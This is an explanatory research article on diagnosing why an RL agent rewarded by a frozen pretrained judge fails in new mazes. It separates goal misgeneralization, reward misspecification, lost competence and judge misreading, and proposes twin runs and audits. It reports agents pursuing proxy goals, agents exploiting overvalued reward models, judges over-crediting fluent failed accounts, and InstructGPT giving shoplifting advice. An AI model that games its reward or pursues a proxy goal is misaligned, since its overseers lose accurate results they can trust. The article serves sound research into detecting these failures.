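# Testing what goal an agent has learned when a pretrained model judges its behaviour

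## Why is a failure in a new environment hard to interpret when a pretrained model gives the reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image, and picks an action. The environment then changes, and a reward function returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over an episode, and the designers can convey what they want from the agent only through that reward.

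In a video game, the reward is easy to get because the game already keeps score. Most tasks have no score. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, give the example of building a house in a simulated world. Even with access to the simulator's underlying state, it is hard to write code that determines whether the agent has built a house. On a physical robot, the reward has to come from observations such as camera images. Researchers have therefore turned to pretrained judges, which are vision-language or language models trained on broad data. These judges score an agent's behaviour against a description of the task in ordinary words.

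When an agent rewarded by a pretrained model scores badly in a new environment, the fault may lie with the agent's policy or with the model judging it. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is later used in, and here it can affect both models at once. Suppose designers want a simulated mouse to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. They train it in thousands of mazes where the cheese is always somewhere in the top-right corner, and instead of programming a reward, they have a vision-language model judge pictures of the maze. They then test the mouse in mazes with the cheese elsewhere and walls of different colours, and the judge gives much lower scores. The mouse may have learned the wrong goal, or it may have reached the cheese every time and been misjudged.

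### How a pretrained model turns behaviour into reward

The simplest judge is CLIP, a pair of neural networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training pulls the embeddings of matching images and captions together. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, use the closeness of the match as the reward. Write **x** for the embedding of the current picture and **g** for the embedding of a prompt that describes the goal. The reward is their cosine similarity:

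$$R_{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{g}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{g}\|}$$

For the mouse the prompt might be "a mouse eating cheese", and every picture of the maze then gets a score.

An embedding also carries a good deal that has nothing to do with the task. The method, which Rocamonde and colleagues call VLM-RM, has a variant that removes some of it with a second, "baseline" prompt describing the scene without the goal: "a humanoid robot" alongside "a humanoid robot kneeling", or for the mouse, "a mouse in a maze". Let **b** be the embedding of the baseline prompt, scale all three embeddings to length one, and let *L* be the line through **b** and **g**. The reward becomes

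$$R_{\text{CLIP-Reg}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl\|\,\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\,\mathbf{x} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{g}\,\bigr\|^2$$

where proj~L~ **x** is the point on the line nearest to **x**, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the formula reduces to plain cosine similarity. At α = 1 all that counts is how far the picture has moved along the line from "a mouse in a maze" towards "a mouse eating cheese". Most intermediate values did better than either extreme, which makes sense, since nothing guarantees that one line captures everything relevant to the task. Lindner, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *VLM-RM*, regard the set-up as a toy model of something broader, the use of pretrained models to oversee other models.

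Baumli and colleagues also start from CLIP but use it to produce a binary reward. They compare the picture with the goal prompt and with a fixed set of other prompts, convert the similarities into probabilities, and give a reward of 1 if the goal's probability passes a threshold. The episode ends as soon as the agent receives this reward. A reward given too early is therefore undeserved and also stops the mouse before it reaches the cheese.

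A success detector outputs yes or no depending on whether the agent accomplished the instructed task. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, built theirs on Flamingo, a model that takes in video and produces text. They fine-tuned Flamingo on clips that people had labelled, so their detector is less off-the-shelf than CLIP. To judge an episode, they cut it into clips of eight frames and prompted the model with a templated question about each one, such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" In their simulated household, an episode counts as a success if the model outputs yes for any clip. In their robot tasks, the first clip has to show failure and the last one success. *TOPReward* (2026) instead derives a graded reward from the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the task being complete.

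Language models do the same job when the behaviour is recorded as text, such as a log of tool calls, a conversation, or the mouse's moves written as coordinates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual formats, in which the judge scores a single response, picks the better of two, or scores a response against a reference answer. *Grad2Reward* (2026) gives a scoring rule in which the judge reads the task, the agent's output and one criterion, then returns True or False. The reward is the criterion's weight if the answer is True and zero otherwise.

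When the judge compares transcripts, its preferences must still be converted into a reward. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), the language model's preferences train a separate reward model, which then provides the reward for training the policy. *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (2024) applies the idea to pairs of trajectories described in words. The method queries the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and keeps a pair only if both answers favour the same trajectory. This check mattered most early in training, when the judge often could not tell which trajectory was better.

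In any of these formats, the experimenter can freeze the judge by keeping its weights, prompt and inputs the same throughout an experiment. This makes the judge consistent, but it can still be inaccurate on pictures unlike those it has been checked on.

### The coin and the cheese

Concern about which goal an agent has learned predates pretrained judges. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) described a thought experiment in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. An agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might go to the doors or to the red objects, because both habits earned full reward in training.

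Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the effect in trained agents. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The designers' intended goal was reaching the coin, and going right was a proxy goal, meaning one that gets nearly the same reward in training but requires different behaviour elsewhere.

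Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and more randomisation reduced it further. To find out which proxy the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall at the end of the level. An agent seeking the wall should have stopped there, but this one kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. However, the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had therefore learned different proxies, although both were trained on the same reward.

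The agent may not have ignored the coin completely. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent blind to the coin would miss it, and their agent missed it less often. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment with another training algorithm and ten random seeds, and their agents got almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. In their version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough to make the agent collect it anywhere.

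The mouse example comes from a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained the agent with the cheese always in the upper-right corner. When they placed the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Enlarging the region where the cheese could appear during training helped, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In another version, they trained the agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded mazes where the red line was in the way. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour, and the training reward did not distinguish between them.

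In a follow-up study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested a mouse policy that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. They ran it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, and it was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close. The network's "goal" is therefore a tendency that varies with the layout rather than a single wrong goal, and a test on a handful of mazes could suggest that it seeks either the cheese or the corner.

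### When a wrong goal counts as goal misgeneralization

In goal misgeneralization, an agent trained with a correct reward stays competent in a new environment but pursues a proxy goal. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the agent must have the capabilities it needs to achieve the intended goal in the test setting, and its behaviour there must be consistent with some other goal but not with the intended one. They provisionally count an agent as capable of a task if tuning it to perform the task well would take little training compared with learning it from scratch. Their definition does not require the agent to represent a goal internally.

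The condition about capability separates goal misgeneralization from a loss of ability. One of their agents earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and learns to do so by following an expert bot. When paired with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, it follows that bot too, still steering round the obstacles while its reward drops below zero, which is goal misgeneralization. When its view is turned upside down, it gets stuck near the edge of the map, which is a loss of ability. The definition that Langosco and colleagues use has no such condition. It requires low reward and a path that looks more like the work of a goal-directed agent than of a mechanical rule. Under this definition, a mouse that walks purposefully to the corner qualifies even if it could never have found the cheese. Langosco and colleagues could compute the comparison between agent and mechanical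 rule in a small grid world, where it separated a misdirected agent from a lost one, but it quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

Reward misspecification is a different fault: the reward itself favours behaviour the designers do not want. The literature often describes the two faults in terms of alignment. Outer alignment is the match between the reward and what the designers want. Inner alignment is the match between the goal the trained agent pursues and the reward. (Hubinger and colleagues reserve the inner problem for agents that internally search for actions serving an explicit objective; Shah and colleagues apply the term to learned goals generally.)

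Langosco and colleagues offer a quick way to tell the faults apart. An agent with a misspecified reward behaves badly but scores well, while an agent that misgeneralizes scores poorly on the same reward it was trained on. This rule works well for CoinRun, but it relies on the score in the new environment being correct.

### Four explanations of one low score

Go back to the mouse whose scores collapsed. Four quite different histories could lie behind the same low score from the judge.

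| Explanation | What the judge rewarded in training | What the mouse does in the new maze | Does it reach the cheese? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward was wrong | Being in the corner, near the cheese | Runs to the corner | No |
| The mouse learned the wrong goal | Reaching the cheese | Runs to the corner | No |
| The mouse lost competence | Reaching the cheese | Bumps into walls and gets stuck | No |
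| The judge misreads the scene | Reaching the cheese | Runs to the cheese | Yes |

One possible cause of the failure is that the reward was wrong during training. For example, the pictures may be too small for the judge to distinguish a mouse touching the cheese from a mouse two squares away. The cheese was always in the top-right corner in training, so this judge would have marked nearly every trip there as a success, and a mouse that never touched the cheese would have scored as well as one that ate it. In the new maze, the mouse runs to the corner, but the cheese is clearly on the other side of the picture, so the judge correctly marks the trip as a failure. *CriticHack* (2026) documents a real case of a similar fault. Training a robot policy to open a drawer, with a visual reward model called Robometer as the judge, raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the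 rate at which the robot opened a different drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own completion signal raised only the success rate.

Now suppose the judge was right in every training episode, rewarding the mouse only when it reached the cheese. The mouse may still have learned to head for the corner, as Langosco's did. It would then take the same path through the new maze and get the same score as the mouse with the bad reward, so nothing in the new maze can distinguish the two cases. The evidence that can is the number of rewarded training episodes in which the mouse never reached the cheese.

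Shah and colleagues met this difficulty with InstructGPT, a language model tuned on human preferences, which gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. They left two explanations open. The model may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and then done the same with a harmful one. Or the people who labelled its answers, who were told to put helpfulness first during training, may have preferred answers like that one.

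Lost competence is usually easier to spot. When the new maze has dark walls, the mouse runs into them, turns round and stops. Langosco and colleagues illustrate this in their conference slides by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives in CoinRun. Some cases are still borderline. A mouse that gets stuck halfway to the corner has kept some of its old skill and may have partly learned a wrong goal, and Mini and colleagues mention mazes in which their policy reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

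In the remaining case, the mouse did nothing wrong. It walks to the cheese and eats it, but the judge returns a low score because the walls have an unfamiliar texture or because the cheese disappears from the picture once eaten. Rocamonde and colleagues showed how strongly a judge can depend on appearance when they trained a simulated humanoid to kneel, with CLIP as the judge. The humanoid succeeded in 36% of attempts with the simulator's standard textures, 91% with more realistic textures, and 100% with a better camera angle as well. The task was no easier, but the pictures were more like those CLIP was trained on. This is evidence about a judge used for training, but the same weakness can make a judge score a finished agent wrongly. *RoboReward* (2026) tested 22 newer models on recordings of real robots and still found large, uneven gaps in performance between different robots and scenes.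 A later section covers the measured error rates.

The judge might also err in the other direction and give full reward to a mouse that ran to the corner, in which case the failure doesn't show up. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes the equivalent error in language-model judges, which can credit a failed agent for its fluent account of what it did. The explanations can also combine, as when a mouse misgeneralizes in half of the new mazes and the judge misreads its behaviour in the other half.

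### Why a programmed reward leaves one explanation out

In CoinRun, the game tracks the positions of the agent and the coin and gives a reward when they meet. This rule uses the simulator's state rather than the image, so it gives the same result for the same event even if the level is repainted or the coin is moved. Langosco and colleagues could therefore use one signal both to train the agent and to establish the true outcome, meaning what the agent did. A low reward meant that the agent had missed the coin, so a judge's misreading could not explain it. The rule is also short enough to read, which makes a wrong reward fairly easy to exclude.

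Programmed rewards can be wrong too. If a designer rewarded the mouse for getting close to the top-right corner, the rule would work in training and fail afterwards. Langosco and colleagues point out that failures of this sort can look like goal misgeneralization. But the mistake is in a line of code and is the same in every maze.

A pretrained judge evaluates behaviour only from the picture or the transcript. Moving the cheese out of the corner creates a distinguishing environment, in which a mouse pursuing the proxy goal behaves differently from one pursuing the intended goal. But it also creates pictures on which nobody has checked the judge, and a frozen judge can be accurate on the old pictures and inaccurate on the new ones.

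It seems better to distinguish this from reward misspecification, although Rocamonde and colleagues use that term for a reward model that generalizes poorly. Errors in training shape what the mouse learns, whereas errors in the new maze affect only the measurement if no training happens there, so the remedies differ. Someone who mistakes a misreading judge for a misgeneralizing mouse will add more varied mazes to the training set and may see no improvement, because the mouse was already eating the cheese. The early CLIP experiments had some protection against this mistake because each included a check that didn't depend on the judge. Baumli and colleagues logged the simulator's true reward without showing it to the agent, and Rocamonde and colleagues had a person label 100 of the humanoid's attempts at each task. Such checks, made in both the training mazes and the new ones, are the starting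 point for the controls that separate the four explanations.

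## How does a fixed judge separate a bad reward from a badly learned goal?

Checking what the mouse did in the new mazes rules out one explanation, that the judge misreads those mazes. The other explanations concern training, and telling them apart requires comparing several mice whose training differs in one respect at a time.

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward or labels are correct. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that an agent trained on labels that are always correct may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and that these predictions differ only on unfamiliar inputs. The experimenter therefore varies how many training mazes have the cheese away from the corner and keeps everything else the same, including the judge.

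### The design step by step

1. Freeze the judge, down to the camera angle, image size and success threshold.
2. Fix the starting policy, the optimizer and the training budget, so that every mouse begins with the same weights and takes the same number of steps.
3. Build several sets of training mazes. One generator puts the cheese in the corner and another puts it anywhere. A share α of each set comes from the generator that puts it anywhere, and only α differs between the sets.
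4. Train several mice on each set with different random seeds. Then stop training and run all of them in the same held-out mazes, where the cheese is away from the corner.
5. Record from the simulator's state where each mouse went first: to the cheese (the intended goal), to the corner (the proxy goal), or to neither before time ran out.

The starting policy matters because old goals can persist through new training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies of them to reach another. In mazes with two objects, the retrained agents still favoured features of the first goal, even features that the second goal lacked. Two mice with different histories could therefore behave differently in the held-out mazes after identical training on identical rewards.

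Changing the amount of training can also reverse a result. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrected faulty reward functions and then trained new policies on them. The new policies did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose task, however, performance deteriorated when training ran for many more steps than it had during the reward correction.

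Brown and Young offer a simple method for the last step. They ran each agent for 100 episodes with each pair of objects, and counted how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. The "neither" count helps distinguish an agent that has lost competence from one that has learned the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used a similar method with a programmed reward and added two checks. They confirmed that their agents still did well in ordinary mazes, and they scored behaviour in the held-out mazes with a second reward, for reaching the corner, that they never used in training. An agent is misgeneralizing if it does well in ordinary mazes and scores well on the corner reward in the held-out mazes, but misses the cheese there.

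An agent can reach the intended goal by accident while pursuing a different one. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the coin experiment of Langosco and colleagues. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where it was placed at random, but a crude policy that only moves and jumps to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's small lead plausibly comes from avoiding monsters and lava. A maze experiment needs the same kind of baseline, which is how often a mouse heading for the corner would run over the cheese on its way. It also helps to leave out mazes where the cheese lies on that route.

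### What makes an environment distinguishing

"Cheese away from the corner" is a rough description, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues give an exact one. They call a single layout a level, written θ. Let *R* be the true goal, *R̃* the proxy goal, and *V^R^*(π; θ) the return that policy π can expect in level θ when *R* supplies the reward, with later rewards counting for less. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal:

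$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\;\subseteq\;\arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is *C*-distinguishing, for a constant *C* of zero or more, if at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible true return by more than *C*:

$$\max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta) > C\quad\text{for some }\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi''} V^{\tilde R}(\pi'';\theta)$$

The definitions deliberately treat the two goals differently, because what matters is whether training in a level can discourage a mouse from pursuing the proxy. Training in a non-distinguishing level never can. Training in a distinguishing level can discourage some such mice, though perhaps not all, because one route to the corner may cross the cheese while another avoids it. At *C* = 0, every level belongs to one class or the other. With a larger *C*, some levels belong to neither, because a mouse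 that pursues the proxy there loses only a little reward.

If walls cut the cheese off completely, the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is, because every policy earns zero under the true goal and is therefore optimal. A generator that places walls and cheese at random will produce some of these mazes, and some with the cheese in the corner by chance, so the real share of distinguishing mazes is slightly lower than the α the experimenter chose.

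Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the change from training to deployment by the share of levels that are distinguishing, which is α in training and a larger share β in deployment. The worrying case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1. The test in the design above is an extreme version of this case, since nearly all the held-out mazes are distinguishing.

### Why a few distinguishing environments may not be enough

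An α above zero is not always enough, because real training stops before it finds the best possible policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues represent this with a slack ε, allowing training to return any policy whose average return in the training levels is within ε of the best. The mouse that runs to the corner loses reward whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so it scores lower on average than a mouse that always seeks the cheese, but training may still return it if its average return is within ε of the best.

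Their Theorem 1 applies to goals scaled so that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that counts as near-optimal in training and is optimal for the proxy in deployment, but whose true return in deployment is more than β*C* below the best possible.

The proof builds the policy directly. In each distinguishing level, choose a behaviour that is best for the proxy and more than *C* short on the true goal, which exists by definition. In every other level, choose any behaviour that is best for the proxy; it is then best for the true goal as well, so the policy loses nothing there. Its losses in training come only from the distinguishing levels, where it can lose at most 1 per level:

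$$\text{shortfall in training}\;\le\;\alpha\cdot 1\;\le\;\varepsilon,\qquad \text{shortfall in deployment}\;>\;\beta C$$

For example, suppose ε = 0.02, α = 0.01, β = 1 and *C* = 0.8. A mouse that pursues the corner everywhere loses at most 0.01 of return in training, which is within the slack, and more than 0.8 in deployment.

The theorem shows that training could produce the corner-seeking mouse. Whether it does depends on which habits the network picks up most easily, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues say they do not model. Raising α just above ε does not make the mouse safe either. The proof allows for a loss of 1 in every distinguishing level, but a corner-seeking mouse that often runs over the cheese might lose only 0.5 on average. Its training shortfall would then be 0.5α, so it would stay within the slack until α passed 2ε.

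The experimenter can't measure ε from a training run, so they have to find the threshold by trying several values of α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 0.1, with 0 and 1 as baselines. Some held-out mazes have no solution, so the runs at α = 1 also indicate the best score one can expect. The theorem also gives a reason to fix the training budget. Longer training should shrink ε, so a mouse with more steps might learn the right goal at an α where a mouse with fewer steps would not.

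### Twin runs and audits

So far the design shows how the learned goal changes with the training mazes. It needs controls to show whether the judge's rewards were any good.

The most informative control is a twin run. For every mouse trained on the judge's reward, the experimenter trains another on the true reward, computed from the simulator's state, with the same starting weights, optimizer, budget and mazes. If the twin also runs to the corner, a bad reward isn't needed to explain the failure. If the twin reaches the cheese and the judge's mouse does not, the difference comes from the reward. *CriticHack* includes a twin in every comparison and measures outcomes from the simulator's state, which the judge never receives.

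The two rewards should have the same form. If the judge gives a reward of 1 at the first success and ends the episode, the true reward should do the same. Otherwise the rewards differ in how easy they are to learn from as well as in how correct they are. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) found such a difference in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*. They trained agents to arrange blocks in a grid world by instruction, using a reward model that learned from examples of finished arrangements while the agents trained. These agents learned more easily than agents trained by the same algorithm on the true reward. In the first 20 million steps, 20–50% of the reward model's positive verdicts were wrong, and the researchers suspect that these early false positives helped the agents get started. So a mouse trained on the judge's reward may outperform its twin even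 if the judge is inaccurate.

A twin run compares outcomes but doesn't show which rewards were wrong. To find those, the experimenter audits the judge by comparing its verdicts on episodes from training with the true outcomes. Bahdanau and colleagues audited their reward model throughout training and found that its accuracy peaked at 99.5%. An audit that finds no wrong rewards rules them out as the cause of what the mouse learned, provided that it covers three things.

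- It has to report distinguishing mazes separately. Suppose α is 1%, and the judge is right in 99.5% of the ordinary mazes but only half of the distinguishing ones. Its overall accuracy is still 99.0%, although its verdicts are worthless in the only mazes that could teach the mouse to prefer the cheese.
- It has to sample early and late training, since a mouse that wanders about produces different pictures from one that has learned to run somewhere.
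- It has to use the episodes of the mouse in question. A judge can be right about one mouse's behaviour and wrong about another's.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues carried out an early audit of a learned reward in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). They wanted to distinguish a reward model that fits its data badly from an agent that fails to maximize a good reward. They held a trained agent and its reward model fixed and plotted learned reward against game score over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If reward and score agreed perfectly, the points would lie on a straight line. When people supplied the preferences, two other possible problems were labelling mistakes and a person wanting something other than a high score. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the person penalized dying even though the game did not.

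An audit that finds no problems supports conclusions only about the situations it covered. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that closely matched the true one on the transitions used to train it, although it computed something different. In another small grid world, its values were substantially off, yet policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The researchers attribute this to luck. They also describe a world containing an object that destroys goals. In that world, the same learned reward would lead an agent to the object, and the true return would be zero.

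### Training a new policy against a frozen reward

The remaining control is to train a fresh mouse, with the original starting weights, in the held-out environment on the frozen judge's reward. If it learns to reach the cheese, the judge's reward is good enough in those mazes to teach the intended goal, so the original mouse's failure can't be explained by the judge being unable to recognise success there. If it does not learn, training a second fresh mouse there on the true reward shows whether the judge's reward is at fault or the mazes are too hard for this optimizer and training budget. The experimenter should train both mice on some of the held-out mazes and test them on others.

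The idea goes back to 2018, when Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games. They normally trained the reward model and the agent together, collecting new preferences as the agent improved. To test the reward models, they froze the one from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, even though the frozen model was fully trained from the start. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose during training while the game score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviour that the reward model overvalued.

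Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) reprinted these curves in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* and argued more generally from such work that when the reward model is separate from the policy, researchers can check the alignment of each one separately. They also used the term "reward-result gap" for the difference between the reward an agent receives and the reward it appears to be optimizing. Goal misgeneralization is one form this gap can take, but sparse rewards, poor exploration and stalled training can also produce a gap.

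Bahdanau and colleagues had used a frozen reward model in a changed environment a few months earlier. After training the agent, they made all red squares immovable, and its success on instructions about red squares dropped from 98% to 52%. They then froze the reward model and continued training the agent in the changed environment. Success rose to 69.3%, so the reward model was evidently still useful there. This was an easier test for the reward model than the maze test would be, because the change affected how the blocks moved but hardly affected what a finished arrangement looked like. They also continued training the old policy, which may have kept behaviours that a new one would not have.

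McKinney, Krueger and colleagues argued in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that researchers should run such tests routinely. They call the agent trained alongside the reward model the sampler and the new agent the relearner. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, they varied how long the sampler trained while the reward model learned from its behaviour. Longer training improved the sampler but made the relearners perform worse. They suggested that a skilled sampler provides mostly examples of good running, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy behaviour that every new agent starts with.

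They traced another such failure in a small grid world, where the sampler mostly stayed in one room. The reward model had little data about the other room and sometimes assigned it spuriously high rewards, which drew some relearners there. Averaging five reward models removed the problem but hardly changed the sampler's performance, so anyone looking only at the sampler would have missed the difference.

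A pretrained judge has no sampler. Its makers trained it on images and text from elsewhere, so every mouse that trains against it is in the relearner's position from the start. The Atari result is therefore a fair warning about frozen judges in general. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they froze the reward, since new preferences could otherwise correct it. Freezing the judge makes an experiment interpretable, but it may be a poor way to train an agent for actual use.

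The retraining test is also harsher than a test of scoring. A new mouse has millions of steps in which to find the judge's mistakes, and it may learn to exploit one that the original mouse never triggered. Failure in retraining therefore doesn't prove that the judge misjudged the original mouse. Success doesn't prove that the judge's scores are accurate either. A judge that misses a third of the trips to the cheese may still teach a mouse to go there, even though its scores understate how often the mouse succeeds. A later section covers how to correct such scores.

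### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an experimenter trains mice on a narrow set of mazes, where the cheese is almost always in the corner, and on a broad set, where it is often elsewhere. For each set, some mice get the true reward and others get the judge's reward. The table gives the percentage of held-out mazes in which they reach the cheese, according to the simulator. The numbers are invented.

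| Reward in training | Narrow training | Broad training | Gain from broad training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 32% | 90% | +58 points |
| Judge's reward | 30% | 70% | +40 points |
| Effect of using the judge | −2 points | −20 points | −18 points |

In the true-reward row, the two groups differ by 58 points. Both had a correct reward, so only the training mazes can account for the difference. If the narrowly trained mice mostly ran to the corner when they missed the cheese, they are a clear case of goal misgeneralization. If they mostly got stuck, the 58 points instead measure how much broad training improved navigation.

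The effect of the reward depends on the column. After narrow training, replacing the true reward with the judge's costs 2 points. After broad training it costs 20. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

$$(70-30)-(90-32)=40-58=-18$$

It means that broad training helps less when the judge supplies the reward, most likely because the judge makes more mistakes in the mazes that broad training adds. An audit that separates corner mazes from the others can confirm this explanation.

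With broad training, the agent still fails 30% of the time under the judge's reward, but the true-reward row shows that 20 of those 30 points go away when the reward is right. An experimenter who had only the judge's row could conclude that broad training had partly corrected a wrong goal, blame the remaining failures on that goal, and add still more mazes. An experimenter who had only the narrow column could conclude that the judge does almost no harm.

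The reward's share of the total drop, from 90% to 30%, depends on the order of the changes because they interact. Narrowing the mazes first produces a drop of 58 points, and switching to the judge then adds 2. Switching to the judge first produces a drop of 20 points, and narrowing the mazes then adds 40. Averaging the two orders gives 49 points for the mazes and 11 for the reward, but it seems more useful to report all four cells.

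The 2-point difference in the narrow column is evidence that the judge did little additional harm to these mice, but it is weak evidence that the judge's verdicts were accurate. If a mouse heading for the corner runs over the cheese in about 30% of the held-out mazes, both groups scored the same as a mouse indifferent to cheese would, and a much worse judge might have produced the same 30%.

Estimates of interactions are also noisy. Suppose that mice trained under identical conditions vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that each cell averages five mice. Each cell has a standard error of about 4.5 points, and the interaction, which combines all four cells, has a standard error of about 9. An interaction of 18 points would be only two standard errors from zero. Running each mouse in thousands more mazes would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from having few mice. With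 twenty mice per cell, the standard error of the interaction falls to about 4.5.

### Why freezing the judge does not freeze its accuracy

The judge in the example was identical in every run, but the quality of its rewards changed because a broader training set contains different pictures. If the judge errs in 1% of episodes with the cheese in the corner and 20% of episodes with the cheese elsewhere, its overall error rate is about 1.2% at α = 0.01 and 10.5% at α = 0.5. Widening the training set therefore changes both the mazes and the reliability of the reward, and only comparison with the true-reward twins can separate the two effects.

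There is reason to expect more errors in distinguishing mazes, where the cheese is not in the corner. A judge that responds only to "mouse in the corner" is right about every trip when the cheese is there too, so an audit confined to narrow training mazes could find no errors. This makes no difference to the narrowly trained mouse, which got the right reward every time. But a mouse in broad training would get the wrong reward in the distinguishing mazes, where it needs the right one to learn to seek the cheese rather than the corner.

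In their theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train the agent in distinguishing levels, and that the reward there is reliable and favours the true goal. They acknowledge that in practice rewards may be wrong in such corner cases. When a pretrained judge provides the reward, someone has to check the assumption.

A small extension of their argument shows what is at stake. Take a judge that pays 1 or 0 per episode, and compare a mouse that always reaches the cheese with one that always runs to the corner. In distinguishing mazes, let *s* be the judge's sensitivity, the share of true successes it calls successes, and *t* its specificity, the share of true failures it calls failures. The cheese-seeker gets paid in a share *s* of these mazes and the corner-seeker in a share 1 − *t*. In the other mazes both do the same thing and get the same pay. Over the whole training set,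 the cheese-seeker's lead is

$$\alpha\,\bigl[s-(1-t)\bigr]=\alpha\,(s+t-1)$$

With a perfect judge, the lead is α. With *s* = 0.9 and *t* = 0.7, it shrinks to 0.6α, so the corner-seeker stays within the slack ε until α reaches about 1.7ε. Such a judge can still teach the right goal, but training needs more distinguishing mazes. If *s* + *t* = 1, the judge rewards both habits equally often, so even broad training doesn't favour the cheese. If *s* + *t* < 1, adding distinguishing mazes favours the corner-seeker, because the judge rewards running to the corner more often.

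The calculation assumes the judge's errors are random. If they follow a pattern, for example if the judge misses the cheese against dark walls, a mouse could learn to seek the cheese in light mazes and the corner in dark ones. An average over all held-out mazes would hide this difference.

### Reading the results

The table below matches patterns of results to explanations. "Reaches" means the true outcome in held-out distinguishing mazes. Each pattern needs enough mice per cell to distinguish it from the variation between training runs.

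| Pattern of results | Explanation it favours | What to check before accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| After narrow training, mice on both rewards run to the corner; after broad training, both reach the cheese | Goal misgeneralization in the narrowly trained mice | A clean audit of the narrow training episodes |
| On the same mazes, true-reward mice reach the cheese and the judge's mice run to the corner | The judge's reward was wrong in training | Whether the judge paid for trips that missed the cheese or withheld pay from trips that reached it |
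| The two rewards give similar results after narrow training, but the judge's mice do much worse after broad training | The judge is less accurate in the mazes that broad training adds | An audit that reports distinguishing mazes separately |
| Mice on both rewards often reach neither the cheese nor the corner | Lost competence | Performance in ordinary mazes, and whether the held-out mazes have solutions |
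| A mouse reaches the cheese but the judge scores it low | The judge misreads the held-out mazes | The judge's verdicts on known successes and failures there |
| A fresh mouse trained in the held-out mazes reaches the cheese with the true reward but not with the judge's | The judge's reward cannot teach the task there | Whether the fresh mouse found a loophole that the original mouse never used |
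| Fresh mice fail in the held-out mazes with either reward | The task is too hard for this optimizer and budget, so the test is uninformative about the judge | A longer run on the true reward |
| The judge's mice do better than their true-reward twins | The judge's reward is easier to learn from | Whether both rewards have the same form, and how many early payments were mistaken |

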